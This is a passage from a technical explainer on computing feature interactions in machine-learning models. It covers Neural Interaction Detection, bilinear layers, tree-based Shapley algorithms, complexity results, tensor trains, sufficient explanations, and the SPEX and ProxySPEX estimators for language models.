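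The method relies on the fact that features can interact only if they all feed into a common hidden unit. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer. If each of those units does not depend on at least one feature in the group, the output is a sum of functions that each omit a feature, so by definition the group does not interact.

Most networks connect every feature to every unit, so this fact alone excludes nothing. Neural Interaction Detection therefore also considers the sizes of the weights:

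1. Train a network with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero.
2. For each unit in the first hidden layer, multiply the absolute weights along every path from that unit to the output, and add up the products. The total, z, is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with that unit.
3. Score a group of features at that unit as z times the smallest absolute weight that connects any of them to it.
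4. Add up the group's scores over all units. To avoid trying every group, consider only the two features with the largest weights at each unit, then the top three, and so on.
5. Add the highest-ranked groups one by one to a simpler additive model, and stop when its accuracy no longer improves.

With 100 features and 140 units, step 4 considers at most 13,860 groups instead of about 10³⁰.

In the loan network, the values of z are 10, 20 and 30, and every connection from a feature has a weight of 1 or 0. The interaction score is 20 + 30 = 50 for income and record, and 30 for each of the other two pairs. If we change the output weights from 20 and 30 to −20 and −30, having several features together lowers the network's output, but the interaction scores stay the same because the formula uses only absolute weights. The formula also gives no interaction scores for a particular applicant.

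The formula also ignores biases. Without the −1 and −2, the network computes 60x₁ + 50x₂ + 30x₃ for every yes/no applicant, a function with no interactions. Neural Interaction Detection still reports 50, 30 and 30.

A related problem is that the separate effects of features sometimes pass through shared units in a trained network. Tsang and colleagues therefore also tried adding a small network for each feature to capture its separate effect. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a true interaction ranks above a false one. The additional networks raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.996 on one test function, but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.70 on another because they approximated a real interaction among three features.

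Both versions had an average AUC of 0.92 for pairs on ten artificial functions with known interactions. Additive Groves, which retrains tree models with and without each interaction, reached 0.87, and a method based on the H-statistic reached 0.76. This comparison somewhat favours Neural Interaction Detection, because Tsang and colleagues used the same ten functions to choose the smallest weight for step 3 over alternatives such as the average. But in a separate test with 1,000 features and 950 interacting pairs, the method's AUC was 0.984.

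High-order interactions are harder to read. Tsang and colleagues report that the method often misidentifies three linked pairs, as in x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, as one interaction of order three. On a dataset for telling letters A–M from N–Z, it found a single interaction of all 16 features, which may be true of the network but explains little.

A successor, Persistence Interaction Detection, uses the weights of every layer to decide which features belong together (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*). It starts with only the strongest connection in the network and adds the others from strongest to weakest. An interaction begins when connections link a group of features to the output, and ends when another feature joins the group. The longer it lasts, the higher its score. Liu and colleagues report better detection than earlier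 methods, but their scores also use absolute weights, so they have no sign.

### Layers whose weights are interactions

We could avoid some of these problems by building networks whose weights are easier to analyse. In a *bilinear layer*, each unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them:

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) × (v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …).

Multiplying out gives a term w_i v_j x_i x_j for every pair of inputs, so we can read the strength and sign of each pair's interaction directly from the weights. Terms with i = j involve only a single input. For any output of the layer, we can collect these coefficients in a table Q, with a row and a column for each input. The tables for all outputs form a three-dimensional array, or tensor, which describes the layer completely.

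A large table is hard to read, so Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, split it into *eigenvectors*, patterns of inputs that contribute to the output separately:

output = Σ λ_i × (match between the input and pattern i)².

The number λ_i, called an eigenvalue, gives the strength and sign of the pattern's effect. For the AND rule written as 80 × fever × cough, Q has zeros on the diagonal and 40 in the other two places. The decomposition is

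80 × fever × cough = 20(fever + cough)² − 20(fever − cough)².

A patient with both symptoms gets 80 − 0 = 80, and a patient with only a fever gets 20 − 20 = 0. The formula is exact and needs no data, masking or baseline. But it uses two patterns to describe one interaction, so an eigenvector is not the same as an interaction between particular features.

Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear networks to recognise handwritten digits. Only a few of each digit's 512 eigenvalues were large, and keeping a handful of patterns per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest patterns were similar when they trained the network again, with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means identical.

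They also tried a puzzle from an interpretability competition, in which a network labels an image "true" if it resembles either a hidden target image or the target's negative. Earlier solvers had needed several techniques, the original dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the task and found the rule in a single eigenvector. They could not have done this with the competition's network because it was not bilinear.

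A person still has to interpret the patterns. Pearce and colleagues, for example, describe two patterns for the digit 5 as detectors of its top stroke because that is what the pictures look like. How readable the pictures are also depends on training. Without added noise in the training images, the patterns concentrated on a few outlying pixels. These pixels were still informative, because they showed that the network had overfitted its training images. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) also found that noisy training made features easier to interpret.

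In a language model, the inputs to a layer are thousands of numbers that mean little individually. Researchers often train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite them as a combination of a few directions from a long list. People then name a direction after reading texts in which it is active. Using such directions as inputs and outputs, Pearce and colleagues found a small group of interactions that reverses the sentiment of the word after "not". The weights determine the size of each interaction exactly, but the list of directions depends on the autoencoder's training, and calling a direction "negation" is a human judgement.

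When trained for the same time, bilinear layers performed as well as SwiGLU, a layer common in leading language models. When trained on the same amount of data, they performed marginally worse. SwiGLU also multiplies two weighted sums, but it first passes one of them through a curved function. This prevents the exact decomposition, so the method does not apply to most deployed models.

Depth is a problem even for bilinear networks, because each layer can double the order of the interactions. Two layers can produce interactions of order four, and five layers can produce interactions of order 32. With 512 inputs, a single table for one layer has about 260,000 entries, while the corresponding array for two layers has about 69 billion.

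### Attention scores

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do contain one step that is bilinear. In *attention*, each word collects information from other words, and a score determines how much it takes from each. The model computes a *query* from the word that is collecting and a *key* from the word it might collect from, and the score is their dot product, up to a constant factor. If x and y are the lists of numbers for the two words, then

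score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = Σ over i, j of M_ij x_i y_j,

where W_Q and W_K are weight tables and M = W_QᵀW_K. So the score is a sum of interactions between one number from the query side and one from the key side, much like the similarity that BiLRP explains.

We can rewrite the sum in terms of named directions. Suppose "bad" contains the direction "adjective" with strength 2 and "negative word" with strength 1, and an earlier "not" contains "negation" with strength 3. If the weights give 0.5 to the pair "adjective" and "negation" and 1 to the pair "negative word" and "negation", the score is 2 × 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 × 1 = 6. Each term is zero if either of its directions is absent. The arithmetic is exact for these directions, but people choose the names, as with bilinear layers, and an autoencoder's directions usually reproduce the original numbers only approximately.

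An interaction in the score also may not carry over to the prediction. The model turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1, so each word's share depends on the other words' scores. A word with a score of 2 gets 88% of the attention if the only alternative has a score of 0. Adding a third word with a score of 4 reduces that share to 12% without changing the first word's score. Other weights then determine what information the word passes on, and later layers mix it with the results of many other attention steps.

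To explain the final prediction, a method therefore has to follow these effects through the whole network. Symbolic XAI does this for BERT, an early transformer, by applying propagation rules to walks between words, which again requires choosing rules for each type of layer.

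## Exact computation when the model's structure allows it

For decision trees and a few other kinds of model, exact Shapley values and interactions take seconds to compute, and the user doesn't have to choose a propagation rule. The methods use the model's structure to avoid evaluating most of the 2ⁿ masked inputs. Complexity theory suggests that no such shortcut works for all models.

### Why exact scores are hard in general

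A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A task is *#P-hard* ("sharp-P-hard") if a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large family of counting problems in polynomial time, such as counting the combinations of yes/no values that satisfy a logical formula. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

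*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for value functions that average over the data and features that are independent, computing a model's Shapley values is as hard as computing its average output. The Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average. To get the Shapley values from averages, we compute the average repeatedly, each time making the explained case's feature values more likely by a different amount. We then solve a system of linear equations to separate the contributions of feature sets of different sizes.

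The average is easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. It is #P-hard for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, and for neural networks that use the same curve. With logistic regression, a lender can avoid the problem by explaining the weighted sum instead of the probability.

Dependence between features makes exact Shapley values harder to compute if v(S) is the model's average output over cases that share the known values. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing them from a table of data is then #P-hard, even for a model that just returns one of its features. Computing the average output of such a model takes a single pass through the table.

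Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compared several value functions. Together with the earlier results, their theorems give this picture for real, correlated data:

| Model | Single baseline | Average that ignores correlations | Average over cases that share the known values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums or averages of trees | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
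| Trees that vote on a class | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural networks with S-shaped curves | hard | hard | hard |

A bank can therefore compute exact scores for a random forest's average output, but generally not for the approve-or-decline decision its trees reach by majority vote.

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions under which exact SHAP scores for yes/no models can be computed in polynomial time. The paper represents a model as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The inputs of an AND gate must not share any features, and at most one input of an OR gate may be true at a time. If the features are also independent, probabilities multiply at AND gates and add at OR gates, so a single pass through the circuit gives the average output. Decision trees meet both conditions because every case reaches exactly one leaf.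 Dropping either condition makes the scores #P-hard to compute.

Even approximating the scores can be hard for rules such as "approve if the applicant has income and savings, or income and a guarantor", where more than one alternative may be true at once. Arenas and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that no efficient method can guarantee a small percentage error for such rules, or reliably determine which of two features scores higher. Random sampling can still guarantee a small absolute error, which is often enough, but not when scores are close to zero or nearly tied.

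All these theorems describe how the work grows in the worst case. A neural network with 12 features has only 4,096 masked inputs, so a computer can run the network on all of them.

### Adding up the leaves of a tree

The loan rule is a small decision tree. It splits first on income, then on the repayment record and then on savings, and its four leaves have scores of 0, 10, 30 and 60. Each masked input reaches exactly one leaf, so the value function is a sum of four functions, one per leaf. Each function equals its leaf's score on the masked inputs that reach that leaf and 0 on all others. Because the interaction indices are linear, we can compute them for each function separately and add the results.

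For the Shapley interaction of income and record, we calculate v(both) − v(income) − v(record) + v(neither) for each leaf, once with savings masked and once with savings present, and take the average:

| Leaf | Features needed to reach it | Savings masked | Savings present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | income, no record | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 30 | income and record, no savings | 30 | 0 | 15 |
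| 60 | all three | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Total | | 20 | 50 | 35 |

The leaf worth 10 contributes −10 because an applicant reaches it with income alone but no longer reaches it once a clean record is added. The total of 35 matches the score calculated earlier from all the masked inputs.

There is a formula for each leaf's contribution, so we don't need to list the masked inputs at all. For a leaf with score c and a set S of features on its path, the contribution to the Shapley interaction is

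c × (−1)^u × r! ℓ! / (r + ℓ + 1)!

Here u is the number of features in S that must be absent to reach the leaf. Among the other features on the path, r is the number that must be present and ℓ is the number that must be absent. The leaf with value 30 has u = 0, r = 0 and ℓ = 1, so it contributes 30 × ½ = 15. If S includes a feature that is not on the path, the leaf contributes nothing.

In May 2026, Thies and colleagues derived a formula of this kind for every index that is a weighted sum of Möbius coefficients. Only the last factor differs between indices. For the Möbius coefficient itself, that factor is 1 if r = 0 and 0 otherwise, so the leaves contribute 0, −10, 30 and 0, which add up to 20.

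Computing each interaction takes one pass through the tree. Only features that share a path can interact, so a collection of 100 trees, each with six levels of splits and 64 leaves, has at most 128,000 nonzero interactions of order three, even if the data have thousands of features. An earlier method that uses Fourier coefficients takes time that grows like 4^d for trees of depth d. Thies and colleagues developed their formula for trees fitted as proxies for other models, but it also applies to tree models themselves.

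Most real trees split on numeric thresholds, such as an income above 40,000. For these trees, we compare the applicant with the baseline at each split on the way to a leaf. If both would continue towards the leaf, the split adds no condition. If only the applicant would, the feature must be present, and if only the baseline would, it must be absent. If neither would, no masked input can reach the leaf.

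To average over a background dataset, we repeat the calculation for each background case, which can be slow. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that the widely used SHAP software package accepts at most 100 background cases and offers no interaction scores for this version. The paper presents a faster algorithm, Woodelf, that computes Shapley and Banzhaf values and interactions. For the version of Shapley values described next, Woodelf's preparation time grows like 3^D with tree depth D, and 3^D is 729 at depth 6 and about 43 million at depth 16.

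### TreeSHAP and its successors

TreeSHAP, the algorithm from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, usually runs without background data. When a split uses a missing feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. It tracks all subsets of features together as it moves down the tree, so its running time per case grows with the number of leaves times the square of the depth.

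This shortcut can make the scores depend on how the tree is arranged. Suppose 40% of patients have both fever and cough, 40% have neither, and 10% have each symptom alone. A tree for the AND rule can split on either symptom first, and the two trees predict the same risk for any given patient. For a patient with both symptoms, TreeSHAP gives 36 points to fever and 12 to cough if the tree splits on fever first, and the reverse if it splits on cough first.

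This is because a tree that splits on fever first gives the no-fever branch a weight of one half when fever is missing, even for a patient with a known cough, although only 20% of coughing patients have no fever. Averaging correctly over patients who share the known symptoms would give each symptom 24 points. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that TreeSHAP does not compute these averages correctly, although its description had suggested that it did. They also proved that computing them is #P-hard, so a fast and exact fix is unlikely.

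For pairs, the same software reports *SHAP interaction values*, which are the n-Shapley values of order 2 with each pair's score split in half. For example, a score of 35 for income and record becomes two values of 17.5.

*Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to interactions of any order. Its algorithm, TreeSHAP-IQ, represents the subsets of features on each path by a polynomial and updates it during a single pass through the tree. It was about 10,000 times faster than a naive calculation on German credit data with 20 features, but no faster on California housing data with eight.

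In one California prediction, most of the price increase that seemed to come from latitude alone came from its interaction with longitude, because the model relied on the exact location. For one German credit applicant, Muschalik and colleagues calculated all interactions up to order seven. The effects faded at order five, and those of orders six and seven were almost absent. TreeSHAP-IQ still becomes slow when there are many features, because its running time for three-way interactions grows with the square of the number of features.

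A newer algorithm replaces most of this bookkeeping with an average over probabilities. Suppose every other feature is present with probability p. In the loan rule, adding income then raises the score by 10 + 20p + 30p² on average. At p = ½ this increase is 27.5, the Banzhaf value, and its average over all p from 0 to 1 is 30, the Shapley value. Gauss–Legendre quadrature computes such averages exactly from a few chosen values of p. Two are enough here, because the increase is 15.6 at p = 0.21 and 44.4 at p = 0.79, which average to 30.

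Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, apply this technique to TreeSHAP's scores and to interactions of any order. Eight values of p are exact if no path contains more than 16 different features. In practice, eight also gave scores as accurate as single-precision numbers allow for much deeper trees, while TreeSHAP's rounding errors became serious beyond depth 32. The new method is now part of XGBoost. Running times on an ordinary processor were:

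| Task | Model | Earlier method | Quadrature-TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features, 1,000 cases | census data, 1,000 trees | 7.8 s | 1.3 s |
| Single features, 1,000 cases | clothing images, 10,000 trees | 51.8 s | 5.6 s |
| Pairs, 100 cases | census data, 1,000 trees | 32.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Pairs, 100 cases | clothing images, 10,000 trees | over 600 s | 12.9 s |
| Triples, 1 case | forest cover, 8,000 trees | 25.5 s | 0.96 s |
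| Triples, 1 case | California housing, 1,000 trees | over 600 s | over 600 s |

The earlier method is TreeSHAP for single features and pairs, and TreeSHAP-IQ for triples. The tests on triples used slower Python code. The computation in the last row takes a long time even though it runs in polynomial time, because the housing model's trees have about 3,700 leaves each.

Wettenstein and colleagues found that, on graphics processors, an older program was still faster for pairs of features on 3 of 11 models. For single features, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports shorter times than Quadrature-TreeSHAP in 17 of 18 tests.

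### Models with low order or limited reach

If we know that a model has no interactions above a certain order, we can compute its Shapley values without knowing anything else about its structure. Hu and Wang show that for order two, each feature's value requires only four model outputs. We measure how the output changes when we add the feature to a set of other features, do the same with the set of all the remaining features, and average the two changes. For orders three and four with n features, the method needs 2n outputs per feature, all with nearly every feature masked or nearly every feature present. For orders five and six with 100 features, it needs 9,902 outputs per feature.

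Shallow trees have a low order by construction, but neural networks are rarely guaranteed to, and assuming the wrong order can lead to large errors. If a model is an AND of ten features worth 60 points, each feature's Shapley value is 6, but the formula for order four gives −15.

When the order is unknown, Hu and Wang suggest raising it step by step until the scores stop changing. This works well if high-order interactions are weak. But the scores can also stop changing when those interactions are strong, because the early steps include no masked inputs with about half of the features present.

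Graph neural networks can also limit interactions. After two layers, the numbers at a node depend only on nodes at most two steps away. If the prediction is a weighted sum of the final numbers at all nodes, features can interact only if they all lie within two steps of the same node. In a chain of 30 atoms, each atom has at most five atoms within two steps, counting itself. Every interaction can therefore be computed by running the model on at most 30 × 2⁵ = 960 masked inputs, instead of 2³⁰, or about a billion.

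*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) turns this idea into an algorithm, GraphSHAP-IQ. Its scores come from masking nodes, so unlike the walk scores described earlier, they don't depend on propagation rules. In molecules the method found important groups of atoms such as benzene rings, and in water networks it traced the path of chlorine.

The condition on the output is essential because adding up the nodes' numbers and passing the total through another neural network, as many graph networks do, can make any two nodes interact. The savings also shrink as networks get deeper or graphs denser, and they disappear if every node is within reach of every other.

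### Tensor trains

A *tensor train* stores a value function compactly, as two small matrices for each feature, one for when the feature is present and one for when it is absent. To look up v(S), we multiply the matrices that match S. The loan rule needs matrices no larger than 2 by 2. With 100 features and 10-by-10 matrices, about 20,000 numbers are enough to store the table of 10³⁰ outputs.

*Interaction Tensor SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) shows that, for a fixed order, the weights of the Shapley-Taylor index also form a tensor train. If the value function has the same form, computing an interaction takes a series of small matrix multiplications. With enough parallel processors, the computation time grows only with the square of the logarithm of the problem's size. The paper also proves that the same task is #P-hard for more general tensor networks.

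Getting the value function into this form is difficult. Every value function has a tensor train, but for 100 features the matrices may need up to 2⁵⁰ rows, and an ordinary neural network doesn't directly provide a tensor train with small matrices. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that exact Shapley values are tractable for binarized neural networks, whose units take only two values, if both the width and a measure of sparsity stay fixed, but most networks in use are neither binarized nor narrow.

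An analyst could instead train a model that is a tensor network from the start. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) gives a method for computing the interaction between two features in such a model. The method evaluates the four combinations of the two features being present or absent, while a single number t controls how far all the other features are present. With n features, the result is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 2, so evaluating it at n − 1 values of t determines it. The interaction is a weighted sum of the polynomial's coefficients.

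*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses tensor trains to compute the Faith-Shap index without assuming anything about the model. The index's formula adds a correction to each Möbius coefficient. The correction's weights depend only on the sizes of two feature sets, so an algorithm can process the features one at a time and keep just two running counts. For n features, existing software built a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ table, which would take almost nine terabytes for 20 features. TT-FSI handled 20 features in under 10 seconds.

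It still has to run the model on all of the million or so masked inputs, and only speeds up the arithmetic afterwards. This helps with a small table of data and a fast model, but not with a language model that takes a second per run.

### The smallest set of features that fixes a prediction

A guarantee is sometimes more useful than an attribution score. A set of features is a *sufficient explanation* if fixing their values guarantees the same decision, whatever allowed values the other features take. Suppose the lender approves scores of 30 or more. Income and record together are then sufficient for our applicant, because savings cannot change the decision once those two are fixed. You could not tell this from the Shapley value of 10 for savings.

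The full set of features is always sufficient, so the aim is to find the smallest sufficient set. A common approach starts with all features and drops them one at a time, as long as the rest are still sufficient, but the result depends on the order. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both income and savings. For an applicant with all three, the guarantor alone is sufficient, but a search that drops the guarantor first ends with both income and savings because it can then drop neither.

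For a neural network, checking the guarantee for even one set is difficult, because a program called a verifier has to cover infinitely many possible inputs. Finding the smallest set is *Σ₂ᵖ-hard*, so under standard assumptions the search can take exponentially many such checks in the worst case.

*Neural additive models* are an exception. They add up the outputs of separate small networks, one for each feature. We can measure how far each feature could push the score towards the opposite decision and add up these worst cases. The number of checks then grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, but these models cannot represent interactions between features.

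Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, studied additive models in which each small network can take a group of features. They proved that the problem is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even if the interaction order stays below a fixed limit as the number of features grows. So a low interaction order makes Shapley values easy to compute, but not this kind of explanation.

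The difficulty comes from features that belong to several groups. Refaeli and colleagues give an example with two networks that share feature 2, where a positive total means approval:

| Value of feature 2 | Network for features 1 and 2 | Network for features 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

With features 1 and 3 fixed, the total is positive either way, so those two features are sufficient. We have to consider both networks together to see this. The first remedy is a stricter requirement, *strong sufficiency*, in which each network may use its own value for a shared feature. The worst case is then −2 − 2 = −4, so features 1 and 3 are not strongly sufficient. The advantage is that we can analyse each network separately and add up the worst cases. Every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may be larger than necessary.

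The other remedy keeps the ordinary definition but requires the interactions to be sparse. It merges groups that share features until no two groups overlap. If the merged groups are small, the search efficiently finds the smallest sufficient set. Few models meet this condition unless they are designed to. If a model has a network for every pair of features, all the groups merge into one, so the developer has to restrict the groups before training.

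Refaeli and colleagues compared both methods with two versions of the search that drops one feature at a time, using models with pairwise interactions on nine tabular datasets. The sparse method gave the smallest explanations on average for all nine datasets and was fastest on seven. On the German credit data, its explanations contained 31% of the features, compared with 55% and 66% for the other searches. Strong sufficiency gave the smallest explanations on only four datasets but was fastest on eight. The sparse models were about as accurate as those with every pair. On the census data, for example, their accuracies were 86.5% and 86.4%.

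The guarantees in these tests cover only small changes, within a distance of 0.1 from the original input, which is partly why some of the explanations are so short. On breast cancer data with 30 features, the sparse method needed an average of 1.6% of them, or about half a feature per case. For many patients, then, no feature had to stay fixed, because no change within that distance could alter the prediction.

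Higher orders also remain difficult. On bike rental data, going from pairwise to fourth-order interactions raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%. The sparse method solved every case at orders two and three, but at order four the merged groups were larger and the search was much harder to complete.

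## Estimating interactions in large models

Exact methods need a short input or a convenient model structure. A large language model processing a page of text has neither, so estimators run the model on a sample of masked inputs and calculate the scores from its outputs.

### Why listing every interaction fails

*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) estimates interaction indices of any order from randomly drawn masked inputs. It multiplies the model's output for each input by that output's weight in the index's formula, divides by the probability of drawing the input, and averages the results.

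We can estimate the score of 35 for income and record in the loan rule by drawing masked inputs at random, with all eight equally likely. We multiply each output by 4 if the applicant has both features or neither, and by −4 if the applicant has exactly one. A single draw can therefore give 240, 120, −40 or 0. The expected value is 35, but the draws vary so much that the average of 1,000 still has a typical error of about 3 points.

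Regression gives more accurate estimates. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) extends the weighted regression behind Shapley values to interactions, one order at a time, with one unknown for every interaction of that order. A regression needs at least as many model outputs as unknowns, so estimating all triples takes at least 1,140 outputs for 20 features and about 166 million for 1,000. SHAP-IQ solves no equations, but it still has to calculate a separate score for every triple.

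Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, put the practical limit for such methods at about 20 features, though the exact number depends on the order of the interactions. In their tests on film reviews, they could compute fourth-order scores for reviews of up to 15 words, third-order scores for up to 31 and pairwise scores for up to 63.

### SPEX: searching with an error-correcting code

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, looks for the large interactions without listing the others. It assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few Fourier coefficients are large. The 2024 algorithm for finding Möbius coefficients made a similar assumption, but Kang and colleagues report that the algorithm fails in practice because it amplifies noise. Computing the Möbius coefficient of ten features requires adding and subtracting 1,024 model outputs, so small errors accumulate. A Fourier coefficient is an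 average of outputs, so the errors tend to cancel.

The search has four steps.

1. *Choose the masks.* Draw eight random sets of features and combine them in every possible way, where combining two sets keeps the features that belong to exactly one of them. This gives 256 masks. Run the model on each.
2. *Transform the outputs.* A Fourier transform turns the 256 outputs into 256 sums, and each of the model's Fourier coefficients goes into exactly one sum. Since few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
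3. *Identify the features.* Choose a test pattern, which is another set of features, and switch those features in every mask, from present to masked or the reverse. After another transform, a large coefficient has the same size as before, but its sign changes if its features overlap the pattern in an odd number of places.
4. *Subtract and repeat.* Carry out the first three steps with three independent groups of masks. When one group reveals a coefficient, subtract it from the sums in the other two, where it may have hidden another large coefficient.

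Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", in which "never" and "fails" interact. The pattern {acting, never} contains one of these two words, so it changes the sign of their coefficient, while {her, never, fails} contains both and leaves the sign unchanged. Each pattern therefore gives one bit of information about which words belong to the interaction.

Testing the words one at a time would take 1,000 patterns for a text of 1,000 words. SPEX needs only 55 because it takes its patterns from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. Such a code adds check digits to a message, and the receiver uses them to locate a few corrupted digits. In SPEX, the features of the interaction take the place of the corrupted digits, and the signs take the place of the check results. A standard decoding algorithm then returns the features. With the settings that Kang and colleagues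 chose, the code can correct five errors in total, so it can still identify an interaction of three features when up to two signs are wrong.

For inputs with 974 to 1,992 features, the search takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 queries, where 56 is the 55 patterns plus the unshifted masks. For 100 features it takes 31,488, so a text ten times as long requires only about a third more queries. The design wastes queries on short inputs. With 11 features, the formula gives 16,128 queries, although only 2,048 different masks exist.

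Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, and on two sets of questions with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. The questions in DROP require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and those in HotpotQA require facts from several Wikipedia articles. For these two, v(S) measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the masked text. The table gives the average R² on random masked inputs:

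| Task | Input length | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Best interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | too slow |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

Where older interaction indices can still be computed, SPEX is about as faithful as the best of them. It trails in the two such cases in the table but leads elsewhere, for example by 0.93 to 0.90 on reviews of 32 to 63 words. On long inputs SPEX beats every method that scores only single features, but it leaves 29% to 45% of the variation unexplained. Its explanations of the longest reviews had an average of 82 terms, far fewer than the number of words. Estimated Shapley values had an R² of −17 on those reviews, much worse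 than always predicting the average output. Shapley values are defined to add up to the prediction, which doesn't ensure that they reproduce the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs.

HotpotQA annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. The ten strongest interactions from SPEX overlapped more with these sentences than the ten strongest from third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf. For one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are sets of words and don't record interactions, which are what SPEX reports. A high overlap shows that SPEX picked relevant sentences but doesn't show whether it correctly described how the model combines them.

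Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that outsiders can only query. They changed the well-known trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. The model was asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the mistake to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a fourth-order interaction that also included "pulling" and "lever", and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original problem.

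Kang and colleagues partly checked SPEX's scores on a second model, a small Llama model that was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, which mentions the strain. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives an extra reason not to pull the lever. Kang and colleagues report no such test for GPT-4o mini, so overfitting is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

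### ProxySPEX: fitting trees to the outputs

Tens of thousands of queries are too many for a large model. ProxySPEX, from Butler and colleagues, uses about a tenth as many by fitting a *proxy model*, a simpler model that approximates the original on masked inputs.

1. Mask each feature with probability one half, and run the model. Repeat this with new random masks.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. Their inputs are yes/no entries for which features are present.
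3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, from the leaves upwards.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients, and adjust them by regression if that improves the fit. In tests on reviews and captioned images, about 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full list.

In step 3, every split replaces the values of its two branches with their average and half their difference. The last split in the loan tree separates scores of 30 and 60, which become 45 and −15. The −15 is the term for savings. The record split halves it and changes its sign, and the income split does the same, leaving −3.75 for the three features together. This is the Fourier coefficient calculated earlier from all eight outputs.

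Butler and colleagues chose trees because they found that the interactions in language models are often *hierarchical*, meaning that a large interaction usually comes with large coefficients for its subsets. They measured this with the *direct subset rate*. For each set with one of the k largest coefficients, they removed one feature at a time and scored the set by the fraction of the resulting subsets that were also in the top k. The rate is the average score. If the four largest coefficients belong to ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three sets score 1 and the last scores ½, because {1} is in the top four but {3} is not, so the rate is 87.5%. On film reviews and captioned images, the rate was consistently above 80%.

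A high rate does not show that the smaller groups have effects of their own. Single features score 1 automatically once ∅ is on the list. An AND of three features also has a rate of 100%, because its eight Fourier coefficients are all the same size, even though it is a single interaction in Möbius terms.

However, this distinction hardly matters for fitting trees. A tree is built one split at a time. The first split already improves the predictions for an AND rule, but no single split helps with a parity function of five features, so there is no basis for choosing the first one. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on artificial functions made of ten such parities. On artificial hierarchical functions, boosted trees did much better than random forests and neural networks.

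Butler and colleagues mainly compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a linear regression that has one coefficient per feature and sets small ones to zero. They gave each method between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n queries, where n is the number of features, or 1,329 to 5,315 queries for 100 features. ProxySPEX was on average 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO and kept improving with more queries, while LASSO levelled off. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the upper end of this range. Including computing time, ProxySPEX reached the same faithfulness as SPEX about three times faster on DistilBERT and five times faster on CLIP.

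### Features that are not words

A feature can be anything an analyst can switch off. In one case study, Butler and colleagues treated each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, as a feature. They defined v(S) as how clearly a network recognises a test image after training only on the images in S. Each new query would require training a network, so they reused 300,000 networks from an earlier study.

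ProxySPEX found redundant groups of near-identical training images, and groups from different classes that together helped the network classify a test image. The evidence consists of pictures for readers to inspect, and Butler and colleagues call their rule for selecting helpful groups a heuristic. For an image of a frog, the rule selected a group that contained redundant pictures of birds.

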